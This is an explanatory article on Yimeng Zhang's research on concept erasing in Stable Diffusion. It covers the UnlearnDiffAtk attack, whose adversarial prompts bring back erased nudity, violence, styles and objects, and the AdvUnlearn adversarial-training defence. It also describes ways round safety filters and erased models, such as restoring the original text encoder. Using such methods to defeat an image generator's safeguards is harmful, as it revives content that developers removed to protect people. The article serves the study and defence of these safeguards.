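# Yimeng Zhang: research on concept erasing in image models and on robust machine learning

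## Zhang's career and the ideas behind the research

Yimeng (Damon) Zhang is a computer scientist who works on the safety of image generators and on more efficient ways to train and run machine-learning models. Zhang's best-known finding concerns image generators that developers had trained to stop producing certain content, such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to the front of a prompt could make these generators produce that content again. A year later, much the same team proposed a defence in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

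### Education and posts

Zhang trained first as an electrical engineer, earning a BEng from the University of Sheffield in 2018 and starting a master's degree at Columbia University in New York that August. Zhang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the Columbia course as ending in December 2019, while Zhang's home page dates the degree to 2020. Both dates would fit if the university conferred the degree some weeks after the course ended. The earliest papers on the home page, also from 2020, deal with video synthesis and with reconstructing images from compressed measurements, which is still close to signal processing.

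Zhang began a PhD in computer science at Michigan State University in January 2021 under Sijia Liu. Zhang was a doctoral candidate in early March 2025 and completed the PhD later that year. By January 2026 Zhang was an Applied Scientist at Amazon in Santa Clara, California, working on multimodal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using images as well as text. The two newest papers on Zhang's list fit that job, as both are about simulating online shoppers.

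### Liu's group and the outside projects

Liu arrived at Michigan State in the same month as Zhang, after three years as a researcher at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, so Zhang must have been among the first doctoral students he supervised there. Liu runs the Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group, whose stated long-term objective is "Making AI systems scalable and trustworthy". The group's work on these two aims is fairly separate. Its research on trustworthiness covers attacks on models, defences against them, privacy, fairness and explaining what models do. Its research on scalability covers model compression and zeroth-order optimization, which improves a model using only its outputs by estimating gradients from small changes to the input or the parameters.

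Zhang worked on both trustworthy and scalable machine learning. Liu's CV of April 2026 lists five representative papers in each area, and Zhang is a leading author of one in each list: the test of concept-erased models under trustworthy machine learning, and a paper on training deep networks by zeroth-order optimization under scalable machine learning. In 2024 Liu won grants in both areas, a National Science Foundation CAREER award for zeroth-order machine learning and an Amazon Research Award for a project on machine unlearning in generative AI. The research funder Schmidt Sciences, in its profile *Sijia Liu*, places him in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme.

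Several names recur on Zhang's papers. Jinghan Jia shares first authorship of the 2023 test with Zhang and, by Jia's own account, is a doctoral student of Liu's who also works on unlearning and alignment. Jiancheng Liu and Yihua Zhang are co-authors of both main papers on concept erasing, and Aochuan Chen is a co-author of the first. The two Zhangs can be confused because they often publish together and publication lists shorten both names to "Y. Zhang". According to Yihua Zhang's *CV*, Yihua has been a doctoral student at Michigan State since 2022 and studies many of the same subjects as Yimeng, including unlearning and zeroth-order optimization.

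Outside the group, Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota co-wrote the 2024 defence. It is formulated as a bi-level optimization problem, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another. Hong has also used this approach with Liu in work on unlearning in language models. Xin Chen and Ke Ding, of Intel's Applied ML group, co-wrote both main papers and an earlier one on video.

Chen was a supervisor as well as a co-author. The research projects from September 2021 onwards are listed below, with the months and supervisors given in Zhang's CV.

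| Months | Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to May 2022 | Compressing object-tracking models | Sijia Liu |
| May to December 2022 | Finding moments in a video from a sentence | Xin Chen (Intel) |
| January to May 2023 | Training deep networks by zeroth-order optimization | Sijia Liu |
| May to October 2023 | Testing concept-erased models | Sijia Liu and Xin Chen (Intel) |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Fine-tuning language models with less memory | Tianlong Chen (UNC) |
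| November 2023 to May 2024 | Adversarial training for concept erasing | Sijia Liu |
| February to September 2024 | Unlearning in language models | Sijia Liu |
| May to November 2024 | Group portraits of chosen people | Tiancheng Zhi (ByteDance) |

The 2022 video project led to *Text-Visual Prompting for Efficient 2D Temporal Video Grounding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which lists Zhang under both Michigan State and Intel, as does the paper on the 2023 test. The ByteDance work was an internship, according to a footnote in *ID-Patch* (Zhang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024). The research for which Zhang is best known took about a year, from May 2023 to May 2024, during which Zhang also worked on language models. Work on the defence began the month after the test ended.

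### How a diffusion model learns

Both of the main papers are about diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Both build on Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator that works on a compressed form of the image. An encoder turns a picture into a smaller array of numbers called a latent, the model adds and removes noise in this latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

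The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. At each step, the UNet uses these numbers and the noisy latent to predict the noise to remove. These numbers enter the UNet through its cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture be influenced by particular words.

To train the model, developers take a captioned image, choose a step $t$ at random, mix in the amount of noise that belongs to that step, and have the UNet predict the noise. They made the noise themselves, so they know the right answer. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

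$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal{D},\;t,\;\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid c)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)$ is the prediction of that noise by a model with parameters $\theta$. The expectation averages over image-caption pairs from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, steps and random draws of noise. Training changes $\theta$ to make the average squared error small.

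This formula applies equally to welcome and unwelcome content. If the training set includes captioned nude photographs, a model that predicts their noise well can also generate such pictures on request. It can likewise imitate a living artist's style if the training set includes that artist's captioned work.

One more piece of machinery belongs here, because concept erasing turns it around. When people generate images, the model usually makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, written $\emptyset$. It then exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $w$:

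$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid\emptyset)+w\left[\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid\emptyset)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracket isolates what the prompt contributes, and a larger $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

### Why developers erase concepts

Early developers tried to block unwanted pictures with a safety checker, a filter that examines the prompt or the finished image. Such a filter is separate from the model, and Zhang and colleagues point out in *To Generate or Not?* that users can readily disable it and that earlier researchers had got past such filters. The first problem is most serious when people download the weights and run the generator on their own machines. A company that serves the model from its own computers keeps control of the filter, though some prompts may still get past it.

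Developers can also leave the weights alone and change the guidance during generation to steer it away from unsafe content. This has the same weakness as a filter, because the model itself can still produce the material.

Retraining a model on cleaned data addresses the source of the problem, but it takes a lot of computing and time, and it has not fully worked. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data filtered for unsafe images, but Zhang and colleagues note that it could still generate some harmful content.

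Concept erasing is the cheaper option, because developers only briefly fine-tune a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, style or object. Zhang's papers also call this machine unlearning, a term from privacy research, where it means removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. The term is too strong for concept erasing. Erasing "nudity" from an image model changes how it responds to certain prompts, but doesn't single out training pictures and undo their effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as heuristic and approximate, and a model can respond differently to a prompt while still being able to produce what it did before.

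### ESD: steering the noise prediction away from a concept

Both main papers use Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an erasing method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, as their reference point. Zhang and colleagues chose its objective for their own defence because it struck a good balance between removing a concept and keeping the model useful. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) explains that ESD needs only a text description of the concept, not a collection of images, and that the model generates the training samples itself.

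The method starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with its original parameters $\theta_o$, and acts as teacher to the other, whose parameters $\theta$ change. For a concept to erase, $c_e$, the frozen copy makes two noise predictions on the same noisy latent, one with the concept as prompt and one with the empty prompt. ESD combines them into a target for the trainable copy:

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid c_e)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid\emptyset)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid\emptyset)\right]$$

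This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. The bracket is again the difference the concept makes to the prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of that difference to the prediction for the empty prompt, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it, set by the positive number $\eta$. If $\eta$ were zero, the trained model would treat the word "nudity" like an empty prompt. At $\eta=1$, the target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the concept's own prediction is, but in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning minimizes the average squared distance between the trainable copy's prediction for $c_e$ and this target. The frozen copy is then no longer needed, and anyone who runs the new weights gets the altered behaviour, with no filter to switch off.

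There is a reading of the formula in terms of probability. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a negative factor, an estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the predictions with and without the concept then points along the change in $p(c_e\mid x_t)$, the probability that someone would label the image with that concept. Subtracting the difference amounts, roughly, to sampling from

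$$\frac{p(x)}{p(c_e\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Zhang and colleagues give the same interpretation in words.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two variants of ESD. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers and suits concepts like nudity, which can appear in an image whether or not the prompt mentions it. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* used ESD-x to target offensive words that appear as lettering in generated images and found it ineffective. High learning rates also damaged the model's general ability to write meaningful text in images.

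ESD also has a more general weakness, because the only non-empty prompt in its formula is $c_e$. *CRCE* (2025) objects that ESD removes the target concept without regard for other concepts, related or unrelated. Fine-tuning doesn't cover differently worded requests for the same concept, so these may still work. It doesn't cover harmless prompts either, and since all prompts share the same weights, pictures of harmless subjects may get worse. Zhang's attack exploits the first problem, and the defence has to deal with both.

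Researchers still use ESD and have adapted its approach to models it was not designed for. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) uses ESD-x as a comparison method, with 200 training iterations per erasure and a guidance strength of 1.0. Many newer generators, such as Flux, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise itself. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a later method called EraseAnything applies ESD's negative guidance to these velocities.

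### Measuring an erasure

Zhang's papers evaluate concept-erased models mainly with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which the model produces the erased content, so a lower figure means a safer model. The prompts may be ordinary ones or adversarial ones, which a search procedure has altered to make the model produce that content. The ASR therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and a low rate against a weak attack is little evidence that the model would resist a stronger one. The rate also depends on whatever judges the pictures, usually a separate image classifier.

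The second number is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ as a group from real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture into a list of features. For the real and the generated sets separately, researchers compute the mean of those features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, and then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\left(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

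where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better, and two groups with the same mean and covariance score zero. For a sense of scale, Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 16.7 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18.18 after ESD had erased nudity from it, a modest loss. FID compares whole sets, so it cannot tell whether a given picture matches its prompt.

Neither ASR nor FID is very informative alone. A model that generated a grey square for every prompt would have an ASR of zero and a terrible FID, while the original model, with nothing erased, has an excellent FID and no protection.

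## Testing whether erased concepts stay erased

An ASR measured on ordinary prompts describes how a concept-erased model behaves when nobody is trying to defeat the erasure. Zhang and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to defeat it in *To Generate or Not?*, posted in October 2023 and published at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2024. Their test, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from prompts for the erased content and searches for small changes that bring the content back.

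The approach comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on ones with tiny, deliberately chosen changes, so researchers began to measure worst-case as well as average performance. One adversarial prompt that works proves the model can still generate the erased content, and a stronger search might find more such prompts. The success rates below are therefore minimum estimates of how often an erasure can fail, provided the generated images were judged correctly.

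### A diffusion model is also a classifier

The test depends on an idea that Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work on the "diffusion classifier". A diffusion model normally generates a picture from a prompt, but it can also pick the prompt that best fits a picture. Researchers add known noise to the picture and have the model predict that noise with each candidate prompt. The prompt that gives the smallest error is the model's label for the picture.

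Bayes' rule turns these errors into probabilities. If all candidate prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of prompt $c_i$ given picture $x$ depends only on how likely the model is to generate $x$ from each prompt. That likelihood is hard to compute directly, but it rises as the noise-prediction error falls, and the classifier uses the error in its place:

$$p_{\theta}(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{\exp(-E_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j)},\qquad E_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid c_i)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

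$E_i$ is the training error from the previous section, computed for a single picture and averaged over steps and draws of noise. Suppose the picture shows a church and there are three candidate prompts, with these invented errors:

| Candidate prompt | Error $E$ | $\exp(-E)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A church | 1.0 | 0.368 | 67% |
| A parachute | 2.0 | 0.135 | 24% |
| A garbage truck | 3.0 | 0.050 | 9% |

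The model labels the picture "a church". Adding 100 to every error would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between errors matter.

A concept-erased model is still a classifier in this sense, so the test can search for adversarial prompts without a second model. It uses separate image classifiers only afterwards, to judge the finished images. This separation is a strength of the design because the search isn't optimized against those classifiers, so a high success rate is less likely to come from images they mislabel.

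### What Zhang and colleagues tested

Zhang and colleagues tested five erasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing ones with public code and results they could reproduce: ESD, Forget-Me-Not (FMN), ablating concepts (AC), unified concept editing (UCE) and safe latent diffusion (SLD). The first four change the model's weights. SLD changes only the guidance during generation, and the researchers used its most aggressive setting.

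Zhang and colleagues tested ESD and FMN on all three kinds of erasure: harmful concepts, a painter's style, and objects. They tested SLD only on harmful concepts and AC only on style. UCE's developers had also used it on harmful concepts, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce those results, so they tested it only on style.

For harmful concepts, Zhang and colleagues used 142 prompts for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity, all from an existing collection called I2P (inappropriate image prompts). For style, they followed the set-up of the ESD paper and used 50 prompts for paintings in the manner of Van Gogh. For objects, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each of four classes that are easy to tell apart: church, parachute, garbage truck and tench (a freshwater fish). They checked that the original Stable Diffusion drew the objects when given these prompts. They also kept each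 prompt's original guidance strength and random seed, which sets the starting noise, so that a success would come from the altered wording rather than chance.

Zhang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to check the pictures: NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for other harmful content, and a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection for objects. For style, they trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, to choose among 129 styles. In the Van Gogh tests, they counted a picture as a "top-1" success if Van Gogh was the classifier's first choice and a "top-3" success if he was among its first three.

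### How often the erased content came back

Some prompts make a concept-erased model produce the erased concept without being altered, and the ASR counts these too. The table therefore gives ESD's rate both with and without the attack, along with the result of P4D (Prompting4Debugging), a rival test that Chin and colleagues developed at about the same time.

| Content erased with ESD | Prompts | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
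|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Violence | 756 | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
| Illegal activity | 727 | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| Van Gogh's style, top-1 | 50 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, top-3 | 50 | 16% | 78% | 76% |
| Church | 50 | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 50 | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench | 50 | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% |

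Of the 142 nudity prompts, 29 got past ESD unaltered and another 79 did so after the search altered them. The search failed on the other 34. The results for objects show most clearly why developers should test the worst case. Ordinary prompts produced one garbage truck in 50 pictures, so a developer who tried only those might reasonably have considered the erasure complete. Under attack, the number of garbage trucks rose to 12, and the number of churches rose from 7 to 30.

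The other methods mostly did worse, often before any attack. FMN's model produced nudity for 88.03% of the unaltered prompts, so the erasure had hardly worked even before the attack raised the figure to 97.89%. FMN also failed on 40% to 52% of the unaltered object prompts and 96% to 100% of the altered ones. By the top-1 count, UCE failed on 62% of the Van Gogh prompts without an attack and 94% with one. AC's results look more like ESD's, with a failure rate of only 12% that the attack raised to 77%.

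Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESD withstands attack better than FMN and SLD on harmful concepts. Their table supports this for FMN, but for SLD only on nudity, where SLD's attack success rate was 82.39%. SLD did clearly better than ESD on violence, at 62.57%, and slightly better on illegal activity, at 82.81%. But SLD leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't the safer choice for a model that people download. The test also doesn't measure how much SLD's aggressive setting reduces picture quality.

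### The comparison with P4D

Zhang and colleagues present their test, UnlearnDiffAtk, as more effective and faster than P4D. The case for speed is stronger. P4D has to run both the concept-erased model and the original because it compares them during its search. On one professional graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26 minutes per prompt for harmful concepts, against 35 for P4D. The times were 39 and 51 minutes for Van Gogh's style, and 31 and 44 for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk therefore took roughly a quarter less time. At the average for harmful concepts, running the 756 violence prompts on one card would take about 14 days with UnlearnDiffAtk and 18 with P4D for each model tested.

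Judging by their success rates, the two tests seem about equally strong, and UnlearnDiffAtk takes less computation to run. Across all the methods and tasks, UnlearnDiffAtk had the higher rate in 13 of 25 comparisons and P4D in 7, with 5 ties. On objects, P4D beat UnlearnDiffAtk on FMN's churches, 98% to 96%, and tied with it twice, although Zhang and colleagues write that their test was consistently ahead. With 50 prompts, a gap of two percentage points is a single prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage is a little more convincing against ESD's objects, where it led in all four classes by two to four prompts each. The agreement between the tests supports the main finding, since two different searches broke the same erasures at similar rates.

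### Errors in the published paper

The ECCV version reports a top-1 rate of 77% for AC, which is impossible with 50 prompts because every rate must be a multiple of 2%. The true figure may be 76% or 78%. Either would be far above AC's no-attack rate of 12% and higher than P4D's 68%.

The other problem is in the discussion of Van Gogh's style, where Zhang and colleagues put the top-3 rate above 80% in a passage about ESD, but their table gives 76%. They repeated the higher figure in their conference slides. A rate above 80% would be correct for FMN, AC and UCE, and a side experiment on ESD with a slightly different set-up reached 82%, so the figure may have come from either. The table is the safer source, and 76% still means that the erasure failed in most cases by this measure.

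Zhang and colleagues also describe the no-attack rates incorrectly. They say they had confirmed beforehand that the concept-erased models could not produce the content from unaltered prompts, but one model did so 62% of the time. They also say that a higher no-attack rate indicates more robustness, when it indicates less. These errors don't change the results, but the paper's tables are a more reliable source for the numbers than its text.

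### What the test leaves uncertain

The search needs the model's weights. Developers who check their own model before release have them, and an attacker could too if the model is Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Assuming access is less realistic when a company keeps the weights private and outsiders see only the images. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) makes this objection to earlier attacks in general, and adds that attacks which don't need the weights tend to produce gibberish that simple rules could catch. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts often contain gibberish too, so a rule against nonsense might well stop many of them on a company's servers, although such a rule would have the same weakness as the safety checker.

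Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old model, released in 2022, and these percentages can't be applied to newer generators with different designs. Other researchers have also found weaknesses in the methods. In a test of sexual and other unsafe content, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) reported scores under attack of 0.479 for ESD and 0.776 for UCE, compared with 0.801 for the original model.

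The classifiers used to judge the images are another source of error. There is no agreed boundary between safe and unsafe images for a classifier to learn, and I2P has no correct labels to check the classifiers against. Style is even harder to classify. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on WikiArt, as the ECCV paper had done, and found that it named the right style for 85.4% of real test paintings but only 56.7% of generated ones. A classifier this inaccurate on generated images will miss many that do imitate Van Gogh, which suggests that the top-1 rates are too low. Zhang and colleagues had noticed this problem in the ECCV paper and added the top-3 count because of it, but that count may include too many images, since one can count as a success even when the classifier ranks two other styles higher. Comparing each rate with its no-attack rate removes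 part of the error, because the same classifier produced both.

### UnlearnCanvas: what else an erasure removes

UnlearnDiffAtk measures only whether the erased content comes back. *UnlearnCanvas*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, examines what else the model has lost. Yihua Zhang led the work, and Yimeng Zhang is the third of its eleven authors.

The team built a set of pictures with known styles and objects. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used an online photo editor to render every photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylized pictures. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the set and trained a classifier to recognize its styles and objects. Because the styles are so uniform, the classifier identified the right one for 98% of generated pictures. This largely solves the judging problem, but the styles come from an editor's filters rather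 than real painters' work.

The team erased one style or object at a time, then measured how often the erased concept was absent from the pictures, how well the model still drew other concepts of the same kind, and how well it drew concepts of the other kind. A model with Van Gogh's style erased, for example, should still paint in other styles and draw a recognizable dog. The team also measured image quality (FID), running time, memory and storage, for a total of seven measures.

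The team compared nine methods, and none was best at everything. These are the results for five of them, in per cent, where higher is always better. SalUn replaces the erased concept with a randomly chosen one.

| Method | Style gone | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
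| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| FMN | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| AC | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

ESD and UCE remove a style almost equally well, but after UCE the model draws fewer than half of the objects correctly. ESD was the strongest method against most of the ECCV attacks, but after it erases an object, the model gets only 56% of the other objects and 44% of the styles right. When asked for the erased object, the model tends to produce vague pictures that the classifier labels as sea or trees, because ESD's training pushes it away from a concept without giving it anything to draw instead. SalUn has the best balance in the table between erasing concepts and preserving the rest. However, it also comes from Liu's group, and its lead author, Chongyu Fan, is the second author of *UnlearnCanvas*,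 so a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing.

The damage was clearest when the team tried to erase only a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. ESD removed the combination 91% of the time, but the model could then draw other objects in that style only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles only 15% of the time.

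Zhang and colleagues also ran the UnlearnDiffAtk attack on all nine methods. For every method, the attack brought the erased concept back in more than 40% of pictures. For UCE, which had kept the concept out of over 90% of pictures on ordinary prompts, it came back in more than half. Even without an attack, when the team erased six styles one after another, later erasures partly revived styles that the model had already stopped producing.

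## Training a model to resist adversarial prompts

A developer who can find adversarial prompts can also train a model on them. Researchers had long done this with image classifiers by searching for an altered picture that fools the classifier, training the classifier to label it correctly, and searching again. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang's team presented at NeurIPS in 2024, applies this adversarial training to concept erasing. Zhang and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of combining the two, though an earlier method called Receler had already trained small add-on modules in the UNet this way.

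### A game with two levels

AdvUnlearn alternates between an attacker and a defender. In the inner step, the model stays fixed while a search looks for the prompt that best revives the erased concept. The outer step then changes the model so that this prompt fails too. Each change may open a different weak point, so every round begins with a new search. As an optimization problem, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{\mathrm{u}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\underset{c'\text{ near }c_e}{\arg\min}\;\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

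Here $\theta$ is the parameters being trained, $c_e$ is the concept to erase, and $c'$ is a candidate prompt. The attack loss $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model produce the erased content, and $c^*$ is the candidate with the lowest attack loss.

In ordinary adversarial training, attacker and defender share one loss, which one of them raises and the other lowers. The two-level form gives each its own loss. The defender needs this freedom because it also has to keep other images intact, which is no concern of the attacker's. Its loss therefore has two terms:

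$$\ell_{\mathrm{u}}(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c\sim\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid\tilde c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The erasing term is ESD's training error, computed for the adversarial prompt instead of the concept's plain name. The retaining term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes the model when its noise predictions for harmless prompts $\tilde c$ from a list differ from those of the frozen original. Training runs for 1,000 rounds, each with a 30-step search and five harmless prompts.

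### How the nudity results shaped the design

The team first tried a simpler version with only the erasing term. It lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% for ESD to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48. The adversarial prompts had increased the damage that ESD already did to unrelated images.

Adding 243 harmless prompts, of the form "a photo of" followed by an object, brought FID back to 19.88 but also brought back most of the vulnerability. The attack now succeeded on 92 of the 142 test prompts, compared with 104 for ESD, a small improvement for the extra training.

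The big improvement came when the team trained the text encoder instead of the UNet.

| Method | Part trained | Harmless prompts | ASR | Successes out of 142 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | No | 100% | 142 | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | No | 73.24% | 104 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | No | 43.48% | about 62 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | Yes | 64.79% | 92 | 19.88 |
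| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.52% | 5 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.13% | 30 | 19.34 |

Zhang and colleagues tried training the encoder because it has fewer parameters than the UNet, so training should converge faster, and because other generators might be able to reuse it. Earlier research had also found that the parts of the model that control what appears in a picture are concentrated in the encoder. Training more of the encoder's layers improved protection for nudity, while training the first layer alone was enough for styles and objects.

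The results leave some doubt about how much of the gain comes from adversarial training. Applying ESD to the text encoder, without any adversarial prompts, gave an even lower attack success rate but ruined the images. None of the team's tables includes the relevant comparison, an encoder trained with the harmless prompts but not the adversarial ones. There is indirect evidence that the adversarial prompts matter, since building them in two other ways gave attack success rates of 36.63% and 45.07% instead of 21.13%. However, the version that worked best adds its changes to the front of the prompt, as UnlearnDiffAtk does, so part of its advantage may come from training on the form of attack used in the test.

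The team used a language model to remove any prompts that might lead to nudity from the harmless set, because the retaining term would otherwise teach the model to keep some of the content it was supposed to erase. Without this filter, the success rate was 38.03%.

### What the protection costs

Alongside FID, the team used the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better). It fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.290 for AdvUnlearn. Raising the weight $\gamma$ improved the CLIP score but made the model easier to attack. At 0.1, the attack succeeded on 13.18% of prompts and the CLIP score was 0.282, while at 0.7, the attack succeeded on 36.63% and the score was 0.300. The team chose 0.3 for nudity.

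SalUn retrains only the weights most relevant to a concept. Attacks aimed at producing nudity succeeded less often against it than against AdvUnlearn, at 11.27%, but its FID was much worse, at 33.62. Its CLIP score of 0.287 was almost the same as AdvUnlearn's, although Zhang and colleagues say AdvUnlearn is significantly better on both FID and CLIP score. SalUn was also much weaker on some objects, such as churches, for which 62% of attacks succeeded.

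AdvUnlearn did best on styles and objects. Out of 50 prompts, the attack recovered Van Gogh's style with one, compared with 18 for ESD, and churches with three, compared with 30 for ESD. The CLIP scores, 0.308 for Van Gogh's style and 0.305 for churches, stayed closer to the original model's.

Training is slow because every round includes a 30-step search. A round took 78.57 seconds on one professional graphics card, so 1,000 rounds would take about 22 hours. A faster variant replaces the search with a single step and takes 12.13 seconds per round, or a little over three hours for 1,000 rounds. Against the model trained this way, 28.87% of adversarial prompts succeeded, or 41 prompts compared with 30 for the full search.

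The team also moved the trained encoder into other image generators without further training. It worked well in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the original model, where the attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. The rate fell less in two other models, from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a customized model, and from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen. Because AdvUnlearn leaves the UNet unchanged, anyone who has downloaded the model can restore the erased content by putting the original encoder back. This makes the defence similar to the removable safety checker that concept erasing was supposed to improve on.

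Attacks on the encoder's continuous inputs, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, remain a problem. An attacker with access to the weights can choose numbers that don't correspond to real words. Such an attack succeeded on 39.44% of the nudity prompts. For garbage trucks it succeeded on 44%, compared with 8% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Tests by other groups

AdvUnlearn also resisted adversarial prompts well in later tests, though success rates varied with the attack. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, used three ready-made collections of adversarial prompts for nudity. The average success rate was 1.38% against AdvUnlearn, 4.03% against SalUn, 32.62% against ESD and 92.58% against the original model. One collection came from P4D, the rival to UnlearnDiffAtk, and its prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn 1.10% of the time. When Zhang's team ran P4D directly against AdvUnlearn,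 it succeeded 19.72% of the time. A search aimed at one model finds weaknesses that a fixed list misses, so the higher figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

*UnHype* (2026) reports a 3.40% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn, far below the 21.13% that Zhang's team measured. The 3.40% figure needs some caution because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 95 prompts in the described test.

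The measured damage to image quality is more consistent across studies. Farashah and colleagues found that CLIP score fell from 31.45 to 29.17, and *UnHype* reports a fall from 31.33 to 29.27. Zhang's team reported a similar loss, equivalent to 2.1 points on this scale, which is 100 times larger than theirs. Farashah and colleagues also erased up to ten celebrities at once and found that AdvUnlearn preserved fewer of the other celebrities than their own method did. Part of AdvUnlearn's apparent success came from pictures with no face at all, which ASR counts as successful erasures even if the user asked for a portrait. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) scores AdvUnlearn and ten other methods on how well they keep harmless content that often appears with the erased concept.

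Adversarial training has also worked for other methods. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), Receler's model reproduced the erased concept 15.0% of the time on ordinary prompts and 14.8% on adversarial ones, while ESD's rate rose from 26.5% to 66.7%. But resistance to one kind of attack doesn't prove that the concept is gone. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) didn't test AdvUnlearn, but it tested STEREO, another method that trains against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk revived the concept in only 3.7% of STEREO's pictures, but the concept returned in 21.2% when the original model ran the first ten of 50 steps and STEREO's model ran the rest. STEREO also did more damage to unrelated concepts than UCE, which was much easier to attack. A classifier recognized 52.8% of STEREO's pictures of those concepts and 75.0% of UCE's.

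Comparing numbers across these papers is risky. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) point out in *eval-unlearn* that researchers use different data, measures and settings, and they offer a common benchmark for twelve erasing methods. The benchmark is still limited to Stable Diffusion 1.4, except for one method that uses a safety-tuned version.

### When later fine-tuning brings a concept back

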